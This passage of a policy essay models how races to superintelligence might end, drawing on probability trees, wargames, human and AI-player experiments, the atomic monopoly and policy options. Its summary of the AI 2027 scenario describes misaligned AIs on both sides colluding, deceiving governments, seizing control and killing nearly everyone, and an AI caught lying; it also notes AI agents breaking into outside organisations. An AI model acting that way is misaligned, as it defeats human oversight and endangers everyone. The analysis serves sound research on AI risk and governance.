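This test is fair only if the inputs are equally uncertain, and they are not. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates a 7% risk of takeover if countries cooperate and spend ten years on safety, and 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. A close race doesn't allow ten years of safety work, so its risk might plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. As the risk rises across that range, the chance of coexistence in the small-gap race falls from 50% to 17%. Raising the chance of a decisive lead from 10%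 to 50% lowers the chance of coexistence less, from 51% to about 29%. The most important thing to learn about a close race is therefore how hard AI is to control.

In the large-gap race, the biggest disagreement is about how likely the lead is to give the winner a decisive advantage. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks the chance is better than 50% for a country that develops superintelligence alone. A commenter who had also investigated the question puts it below 10%, for reasons much like Fearon's. Lowering this input from 70% to 10% reduces the odds of dominance from 45% to 6% and makes coexistence the most likely ending, at 58%.

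The chance of war might not fall at all. If the laggard still expected the leader to overpower it, war would stay at 20%, three times as likely as the dominance the laggard wanted to prevent.

### Why the inputs move together

Each probability has to be estimated for races that have not already ended in some other way. The chance of a decisive lead may be lower in races where people have kept control, because fast progress makes a lead more decisive and also makes control harder. Suppose, again with invented figures, that fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, people lose control 60% of the time and a lead is decisive 50% of the time. With slow progress, the figures are 20% and 10%. The averages are 40% and 30%, the same as in the small-gap race, where they gave 17% for dominance and 40% for coexistence. Working out the two cases separately and then averaging the results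 gives 13% for dominance and 44% for coexistence, because many of the races in which a lead would have been decisive end in takeover first.

Delaney multiplied his three estimates of how a confrontation over AI sabotage would go, and described the steps as "largely independent". He didn't need to assume independence, because he had defined each estimate as conditional on the steps before it. Estimating each step on its own and then multiplying would be a mistake.

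Combining the best inputs from different races is also a mistake. Taking a 5% chance of war from the small gap, a 20% chance of losing control from the large one and a 30% chance of a decisive lead from the small one would give a 53% chance of coexistence. If Katzke and Futerman are right, no real gap offers that combination, because a gap small enough to reassure the rival is too small to leave time for safety.

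The odds can also change what governments do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between superpowers in which the key variable is how bad it would be to lose control. Under some conditions in the model, a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's own interest. A greater danger of takeover could therefore stop the race and make every bad ending less likely. The tree can include an earlier question about whether the two sides will agree to stop. If a lasting agreement has a 20% chance, the probability of each bad ending falls by a fifth.

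### Revising the odds

Someone unsure whether the gap is small or large can give each version of the tree a weight. With equal weights, the combined chances are 12.5% for war, 27% for takeover, 31% for dominance and 29.5% for coexistence.

Now suppose the laggard releases a model that matches the leader's newest one within two months. If this would happen in 60% of small-gap races and 15% of large-gap races, it multiplies the odds of a small gap by four, from 50–50 to 80–20. The probability of takeover rises to 34%, while dominance falls to 23% and war to 8%.

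Some news changes several inputs at once. If the leader discovers that its rival has stolen its newest model, the gap is smaller than it thought, but the leader may also retaliate. The 5% chance of war in the small-gap race would then be too low, so a forecaster would have to raise it as well as put more weight on that race.

It helps to decide in advance which news would matter. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models choose informative questions, uses the word "crux" for an earlier question whose answer could shift a forecast. If q is the chance that the answer is yes, then

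present odds = q × (odds after a yes) + (1 − q) × (odds after a no)

For example, a crux might be whether AI progress will double in speed again within a year without a matching increase in computing power. Suppose this has a 30% chance and would raise the odds of dominance in the small-gap race from 17% to 35%. If it doesn't happen, the odds must fall to about 9%. It would be inconsistent to raise the estimate after a yes but leave it unchanged after a no. On average, the answer moves the estimate by about 11 points, so it deserves far more attention than a question that would move it by one or two.

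The best questions can also be answered early. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that doubts about whether superintelligence is possible may not clear up until someone has built an uncontrollable system or relations between the powers are beyond repair.

### Odds without a track record

No race to superintelligence has ever finished, so nobody can check these judgments against past results. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for starting odds in comparable cases. Depending on the comparison, the chance that AGI would control the resources humans now control ranged from 5% to 60%, and the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

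Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of estimate "pseudo-quantification" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They make a good case against basing a policy on one number. The tree is still useful for finding which step two people disagree about, and for catching beliefs that can't all be true. Its conclusions deserve more trust if they stay the same when the inputs change a lot.

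A single average can also mislead. Someone might think there is a three in four chance that AI is easy to control, with a 2% risk of takeover, and a one in four chance that it is hard, with a 70% risk. The average is 19%, which is far from the risk they expect in either case. Bates makes this point about chains of very uncertain steps in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, writing that "means are misleading". It would be clearer to give both risks and the chance of each case.

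### Endings that lead to other endings

The odds are meaningful only for a stated date, because the tree stops at the first ending and later events could change the outcome. A dominant state could lose control of its AI, or its rulers could lose power in a coup. The survivors of a war could start another race. If coexistence had a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and its 40% odds in the small-gap race would fall to 24%. Rendall and colleagues consider it almost certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, which would limit how long this kind of coexistence could last.

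Endings also come in degrees, and some are worse than others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about devices in AI chips that could help enforce agreements, uses a model in which a state either wins or doesn't, and defeat by a rival is as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

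This ranking can determine whether a government races. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction whether or not China controls it, holding back is twice as dangerous as building, so the United States builds. But if the United States considers Chinese dominance only 40% as bad as extinction, and thinks China would also lose control 10% of the time, the expected harm from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 9.2% of the harm of extinction. That is slightly less than the 10% from building, so the United States holds back.

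### More than two sides

The tree has one leader and one laggard, but Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of those projects could compete with today's leading companies, but even a few extra competitors change the odds. If two laggards each have an independent 5% chance of starting a war, the combined chance of war is almost 10%. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of building a system that permanently escapes control, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer can determine what happens to everyone. But extra competitors also make a decisive lead less likely, because the leader has to pull ahead of all of them.

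Treating each country as a single side can also hide how close the race is between its own companies. In the scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, three American companies race one another as well as a Chinese rival, and any company that slows down loses to its domestic competitors. The United States could be far ahead of China while its own companies were only weeks apart. The gap between the countries would then determine the chances of an attack and a decisive lead, while the gap between the American companies would determine how much they hurried. With inputs of 20%, 40% and 70%, the odds are 20% for war, 32% for takeover, 34% for dominance and 14% for coexistence. Coexistence is less likely here than in either of the two-sided races.

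## Checking the judgment against games, scenarios and history

People have played out races to superintelligence as games and written them as stories, and history offers a partial parallel in the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. This evidence can show how one event leads to another and reveal moves that a forecaster overlooked, but it can't show how likely each outcome is. If the rules of a game make attacking easy, players will attack often, and playing another hundred games would only give a more precise estimate of how often people attack under those rules.

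### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the race to advanced AI, in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three of the game's designers saw in the 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. A full session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In each turn, which covers about two years, a team divides its AI research among projects and takes up to two other actions, such as hacking a rival or proposing a treaty. It can keep some moves secret. Teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done, and a facilitator then works out the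 results, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe recurring patterns but do not count how many games ended in each way. Often, more than one team finished its AI in the last turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and the story ended badly if any system was unsafe. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure), a forecaster who considered only the winner's system would put the risk at 30%, but the risk with two systems would be 51%.

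No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Ignorance is not a good explanation, because in at least 39 of the 43 games some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Teams playing companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners at the end. Some groups did pause earlier, before anyone had built AGI, and their games often went better. This fits the worry that restraint early in a race is weak evidence of restraint in its last weeks.

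In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Most of these attacks were cyberattacks, but some teams sent troops, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. The attackers often felt justified because they expected a rival's AI to end their independence. Careful safety work did not protect the leader from attack, since a safe system would still have locked in the leader's values. Fighting also made a later AI less likely to be safe, because it destroyed data centres, left the teams with fewer researchers and gave everyone a reason to rush. The three facilitators say running the games made them much more worried about war.

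The games also suggest several moves that a simple model of a leader and a laggard would leave out:

- Players stole model weights or research secrets in nearly every game, often in the last turns. One side frequently led in hacking while the other led in AI, so a lead built up over several hours could vanish in one move.
- In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories. This slowed the American companies but didn't usually decide the game.
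- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.
- Building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up armies, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

Players often refused to believe that one company could become rich and powerful enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wonder whether this is realistic or a failure of imagination, and mention the East India Company as a precedent for such a company. Either way, if few games ended in a company takeover, that would be weak evidence that such takeovers are unlikely.

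There are good reasons to discount these game results. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and wrote the paper. They filled in written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules reward teams for building up power. Most players were from Europe or North America, so the finding that "China" took safety at least as seriously as the United States mainly shows how Western players imagine China.

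Players' refusal to delay is harder to attribute to the rules, but it may not show what people would do in a real race. After four hours of play, people want to see how the story ends, and nobody dies if the game goes badly. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back real training runs in 2026, though neither was about to finish a superintelligence.

### Other exercises

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has its own tabletop exercise, in which one player acts as the AI and draws its goals from a set that includes misaligned ones. In one run, a competent American government that feared AI takeover led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government was equally competent and frightened, but the AIs won easily because China had less influence over the other players. Two runs prove very little, but they raise the easily forgotten question of whether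 the side that wants to stop could make anyone else stop.

Escalation also occurs among players with no special interest in arms races. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an exercise that 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China made more of its own chips, and a short-lived agreement to pause AI collapsed. By the last turn, China was stockpiling food and the blocs showed signs of mobilising for a world war. One participant noted that both runs of the game had ended in escalation between the United States and China. The players had come to practise campaigning for animals, so they probably weren't trying to confirm a theory about AI races. But the game's rules and scenario may explain why both runs ended alike.

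RAND runs a narrower exercise called Day After AGI. Participants play the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. They face a sudden crisis caused by frontier AI, discuss the options their staff present and recommend a response. The exercise can test whether officials would understand a warning and what they would ask for first. It can't show how a race between governments would end, because only one government is making decisions.

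### A race that people played for money

Experiments lose most of this realism, but other researchers can count and repeat their results. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people recruited online play two competing companies. In each round, each company chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development advanced a company by one step and Unsafe development by 1.5. Each company earned 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

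The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company that was further ahead won a prize of 100, and a tie split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was

share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe × maximum risk

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half its rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The company that came second faced no such risk.

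Under these rules, a company has a strong incentive to take a small shortcut when its rival takes none. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one company always chooses Safe. If its rival does the same, each earns 9 plus half the prize, or 59 in total. If the rival chooses Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize unless it has a setback. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, one Unsafe choice brings a risk of only 10%, so the rival can expect about 99.

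Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A test of each person's taste for risk, taken beforehand, did not predict their choices either. Unsafe choices were probably somewhat more common at the 10% maximum, based on the paper's statistics, although one of its captions states the opposite.

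In the main analysis, the best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe was whether the rival had chosen it in the previous round. If the rival had, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. This suggests that carelessness spreads between competitors, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was much smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

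The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and the result was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite: those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Race models differ on whether the leader or the laggard takes bigger risks, and this experiment doesn't settle the question.

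Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading cause and effect into them. In the experiment, a disaster at one company never hurts the other, so it can't test Tan's argument that a disaster shared by both sides gives neither a reason to hold back. Its most useful result may be that raising the danger from 60% to 90% did not make people more careful.

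### The same race with AI players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared the human players with seven AI models that had played the same game against copies of themselves.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

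The human average was in the middle, but individuals ranged from almost entirely Safe to almost entirely Unsafe. Most models stayed within a narrow band. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the humans, but more than half of its games fit none of the common patterns of play.

Pham and colleagues also compared one AI model's choices with a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The mathematical model predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at the 10% maximum, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not among the seven AI models in the table, chose Safe every time at all three levels when the game was framed as a story about technology. One AI model's choices are not a fair test of the theory, which is about which strategies survive in a population over time. But the people in the first experiment did not become more careful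 between 60% and 90% either, which is a reason not to expect real players to respond to danger as sharply as the theory predicts.

The AI players' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model that its company's boss was very daring instead of very cautious raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct understood the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed its choices by up to 34 percentage points.

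AI models are therefore poor substitutes for officials or executives in an exercise, because the experimenter can get almost any result by choosing the model and the wording. This sensitivity would also matter if a company let AI agents decide how much testing to skip. These percentages don't measure how safe a model is in general, since "Safe" and "Unsafe" are only labels for moves in this game.

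### The fork in *AI 2027*

A written scenario has no rules or dice to decide what happens, so its value lies in the detail of each step. The two versions of *AI 2027* diverge at the committee's vote on Agent-4 in October 2027, when both have the same inconclusive evidence and two-month lead.

If the committee carries on, Agent-4's successor becomes the trusted adviser of the company and the government. China's AI is misaligned too, and the two systems arrange a peace treaty that is really a deal between themselves. They persuade both governments to hand control to a jointly built AI that is loyal to neither. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The superpowers avoid war only because the AI systems on both sides have already taken control.

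If the committee slows down, OpenBrain first cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts directly, so that they have to write to one another in English. Researchers then catch Agent-4 lying. OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to an older model and trains new ones whose reasoning people can read. To keep OpenBrain in the lead, the President makes its American competitors sell it most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from about 20% to 50%. Humans keep control, but a small committee ends up directing the most powerful technology on Earth.

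The outcome therefore depends on more than the vote. The slowdown works in the story because closer investigation finds proof, and because the government can enlarge the lead by removing domestic competition. A real committee could vote to slow down and find nothing conclusive, or have no spare computing power to draw on. The measure that prevents AI takeover in the story also makes dominance by a few people more likely.

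The story's forecasts have had mixed results. Kokotajlo and colleagues set it in 2027 because they thought that was the single most likely year, though their median estimates were later. They have since moved their dates back. The story forecast that China would start to merge its AI researchers into one collective in mid-2026, which has not happened as far as outsiders can tell. It also has the first serious warning signs appear inside one company in 2027. In reality, AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, the public heard about it, and two companies stopped some of their training.

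The story's forecast of faster research has done better so far. METR's figures imply that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in 2026. If half of all progress comes from algorithms, as the story assumes, AI was making algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7), compared with the story's figures of 1.5 for early 2026 and 10 for June 2027. The comparison is rough, because METR measured the speed-up against a period when AI was already helping a little. The most important part of the story, the rise from about 2 to 10 within months, isn't due yet.

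A set of scenarios can vary things that *AI 2027* holds fixed. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five: a take-off, an AI industry ruled by a few big companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a plateau. *AI 2027* takes rapid progress as given and has a committee choose how to respond, so its readers can easily forget that progress might plateau. In that case the committee's decision would matter much less, because a two-month lead would never become decisive.

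### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those four years, the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city and the Soviet Union had no equivalent. If a clear lead in a revolutionary technology tended to produce war or lasting dominance, this would have been a likely time for either.

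Some Americans did want to attack first. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Some Air Force officers held similar views, and Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes in the same period. But President Truman opposed a preventive war, and NSC-68, a government strategy review written in 1950 after the first Soviet atomic test, rejected it too.

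Moral objections played a part, as did doubts about whether an attack would work. The United States had only about 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a military study, the Harmon report, examined a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

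The American nuclear monopoly didn't bring dominance either. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the Americans sent bombers to Britain as a signal, but they supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of using the bomb. Negotiations to put atomic energy under an international body, as the Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed, had already failed because the Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs banned first.

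The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, while the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had said three or four. In July 1949, only weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. Soviet scientists had largely copied the Nagasaki bomb, using a design that spies had given them. A government that believed Groves would have felt no hurry to attack, so the mistake may have helped keep the peace.

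| | Atomic monopoly | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a lead into power | Slow, because bombs and bombers took years to build | Slow for weapons, possibly fast for cyberattacks |
| Theft | Shortened the lead | Could shorten it to weeks, though the thief still needs chips |
| The laggard's protection | A huge army in Europe | Nuclear weapons, for the strongest laggards |
| The laggard's forecast | It would catch up | It might fall further behind |
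| Control of the technology | A bomb has no goals of its own | A misaligned system could escape |

The first three rows apply to AI well enough to support Fearon's doubts about decisive leads. The atomic bomb shows that a spectacular invention can remain hard to use against a large country with other defenses, and that the leading country can misjudge its rival's progress by several years.

The comparison breaks down over how each side expects the gap to change. In 1946 the United States had a reason to attack early because it knew its nuclear monopoly would end, while the Soviet Union had a reason to wait because each year brought its own bomb closer. In a race where AI speeds up its own development, the laggard would have the stronger reason to attack, because each month could leave it further behind. The comparison would be more useful if the Soviet Union had expected American bombs to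 start designing better bombs faster than Soviet spies could copy them.

The last row matters for takeover. The atomic monopoly offers almost no evidence about that risk, because an atomic bomb cannot resist being switched off.

Even where the comparison holds, it is only one case. If the chance of a preventive war between 1945 and 1949 had been one in three, peace would still have been more likely, and the records would probably look much the same.

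## Choosing measures that do not make another ending likelier

People usually propose a measure to prevent one particular ending. Export controls make it harder for China to dominate, and a pause gives researchers more time to prevent a takeover. But most measures also change the gap between the racers, the leader's hurry or the laggard's fears, which affects the other endings too. In the hypothetical races used to estimate the odds, for example, a wider gap made takeover less likely but war and dominance more likely.

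### Widening the lead

The case for racing is that a country far ahead has time to be careful. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety. Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024 that the United States could use part of its lead to make AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

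In the race models, a leader with more time takes more precautions, which gives this argument some support. But American companies also compete with each other. If three of them are weeks apart, a 12-month lead over China doesn't let any of them spend six months on testing unless the other two have to wait as well. A longer lead over China therefore improves safety mainly if a rule slows the American companies together.

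Rendall and colleagues point out two other assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan. The first is that China would let the United States finish its superintelligence without attacking, and would then either accept American terms or lose its government without Americans suffering more harm than they could bear. The second is that the US government would want to use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance, but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

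In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more defensive argument, saying that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His claim about Chinese models was strange, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier.

Export controls widen the leader's lead by limiting the laggard's supply of chips. They work slowly because the laggard keeps the chips it already has, and they give it more reason to steal a finished model. They may also reduce the harm a war over Taiwan would do to China, because the destruction of the island's chip factories matters less to China if it can't buy their best products.

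After the November summit, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), but Washington still licenses some. The same month, the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

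The risk of war depends partly on whether China expects the controls to last. If it expects to go without advanced chips permanently, it has reason to think the gap will keep growing. An offer to relax the controls in return for inspections would give it a reason to wait.

Secrecy protects a lead and can stop a nervous rival from noticing how far behind it is. But it also keeps out evaluators who might find a misaligned system or a planned coup. The rival may still assume the worst, as the Americans did about Soviet missiles in 1957, or learn the truth suddenly during a crisis.

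### Asking firms to slow down

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to measure how much rivalry speeds up AI development. In the model, three companies each decide what share of their chips to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company is better prepared when it reaches each level of ability. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

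Each company also wants a commercial prize, which it is more likely to win if it finishes sooner. A company that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together. This modest advantage makes the companies move much faster.

| Situation | Chips spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
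| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule binds all three, but may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

To see why, consider how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. If N companies race, the amount is

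N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Companies acting together would accept a month's delay that removed only 0.25%, because they would count the danger to all three and the prize would go to one of them anyway.

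Gan estimates how much of the extra danger comes from the contest for the prize rather than from each company ignoring the harm it could do to the others. The two causes reinforce each other, so the estimate depends on which one the calculation removes first. On average, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference between the race and the common rule. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the share falls to 44%.

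These figures are illustrative, not measured. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their chips on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. Slowing down helps only if researchers learn more about safety in the meantime. Otherwise, the companies would just spend longer exposed to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them. Gan also assumes that a month of safety research teaches as much early in the race as late. If researchers learn most from the newest systems, an early delay is worth less.

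One company slowing down alone has a limited effect. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two only reduce the share of their chips used for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would achieve. This is consistent with Altman's complaint that slowing down hurt OpenAI, and with Amodei's wish for the law to make companies wait before using new models to build later ones.

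### What the White House Accord changes

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of protection that each company promised: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not address how fast the companies may develop AI.

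Suppose the audits push every company to use 25% of its chips for safety instead of 5%. In Gan's model, the companies respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves fewer chips for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%. Making the accord's four layers into law would therefore help much less than adding a speed limit.

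The audits could help companies pace, an effect that Gan's model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to pace when they can see one another's progress. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so the audits would help with pacing only if the auditors told the other companies enough to reassure them.

An agreement to slow down could also protect the companies already ahead. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the combined value of the companies, as a cartel does, and leaves out what customers gain from better AI. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that this may raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks regulators could treat agreements about safety and research speed differently from agreements about prices or output. A pacing rule might make existing AI cheaper, since companies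 can use chips not needed for research to serve customers.

Newcomers are a harder problem, because a small company can't catch up if every company has to keep to the same pace. Applying the limit only to the most advanced models would leave small companies free, but they would then close in on the leaders, giving the leaders more reason to cheat. A reasonable compromise would let companies that are behind catch up to a fixed level and then hold them to the same rule.

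### Merging the competitors

In Gan's model, companies race less hard when there are fewer of them. Two companies take 28 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five take under 15 months and face an 81% chance. Merging the American companies into a single national project would end the race between them.

However, a merger would also pool the companies' chips, whereas Gan assumes each company has a fixed supply. By Gan's formulas, one project with three companies' chips, still using half of them for capability research, would finish in about 12 and a half months instead of 18. A government that merged the companies because it feared China would be tempted to use the chips to finish sooner. A national project makes takeover less likely only if the government uses its larger lead to slow down. Such a project would also put the most powerful AI under a single authority, which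 would make it easier to seize power at home, and it would strongly signal to Beijing that the Americans were racing to win.

An international project would end the race between its members and give them less reason to attack one another. Rendall and colleagues compare such proposals to the Baruch Plan for atomic energy and expect some of the same obstacles. The members would have to agree on who controls the project, and any of them could leave with what its scientists had learned. A single careful project would probably be less likely to lose control of AI than several hurried ones. But if its leaders seized power, no rival would have comparable AI to resist them with.

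### When openness helps and when it does harm

Openness about capabilities has the most mixed effects. Suppose two American companies, A and B, are racing, and a Chinese developer is some way behind. A is three months ahead of B, and full safety precautions would take a year.

In the 2013 race model, with an enmity of 1, A takes about 8% of full precautions if both companies wrongly believe that it is one month ahead. If evaluators tell them the true gap, A raises its precautions to 25%. But if the companies had believed that A was six months ahead, A would have taken 50%, and the same information would cut its precautions to 25%. Openness therefore makes A more cautious if the companies thought its lead was smaller than it was, and less cautious if they thought it was larger.

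Openness can also help A and B slow down together, since each has less reason to worry that the other is secretly racing ahead. Suppose the evaluators report that A's unreleased model can do most of the work of AI research. A and B might then agree to wait before using such models to train new ones.

Beijing would see the report too. As in the earlier inspection example, reliable information could give a cautious competitor that is behind the confidence to attack. The same report could help two companies agree on a pause but also persuade a third party to strike before the pause began.

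The companies can reduce this danger by choosing what they reveal and to whom. A and B could show each other their capabilities in confidence and show Beijing the limits they have accepted. A laggard attacks because of what it expects to happen next year, so a limit it can check should calm it more than a test score. But secrets shared between companies can leak, and China could suspect that a private agreement between American companies is a plot. It would be safer to agree on the limits, and how outsiders can check them, before anyone builds a model that frightens Beijing.

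Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some work private. Published research also reaches foreign developers, which Gan leaves out. Sharing it that widely would make dominance less likely, but it would give careless developers the same abilities as careful ones, and one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

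Sharing safety research has fewer drawbacks. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods for aligning AI could protect everyone in a similar way, and signal that the sharer doesn't want a race. But safer AI also encourages companies to move faster. In Gan's examples, when safety research becomes more productive, racing companies speed up and lose 26% to 34% of the added safety.

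### Whether states would keep a pause

Many supporters of racing think that a moratorium would fail because each side would cheat. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is named after the game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In the report's model, however, restraint can also be stable. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does.

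The two games can differ in a single payoff, the one for racing while the rival holds back. The table shows one side's payoffs. The trust dilemma figures come from Katzke and Futerman, and the 11 is invented.

| One side's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in the trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's table seems to have the 0 and the 2 swapped. In the printed version, a side would do best to hold back even if its rival raced, which contradicts their argument.

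In the trust dilemma, a side that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q gets 10q points on average by holding back and 1 + q by racing. For holding back to be better, q only has to be above 1/9, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns one more point whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice.

The game the governments are playing depends on what they expect a lone racer to get. Katzke and Futerman set this value at 2 because they think the racer would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A government that expects none of these would set it much higher. Persuading governments that the dangers are real could therefore do more for a moratorium than urging them to trust each other.

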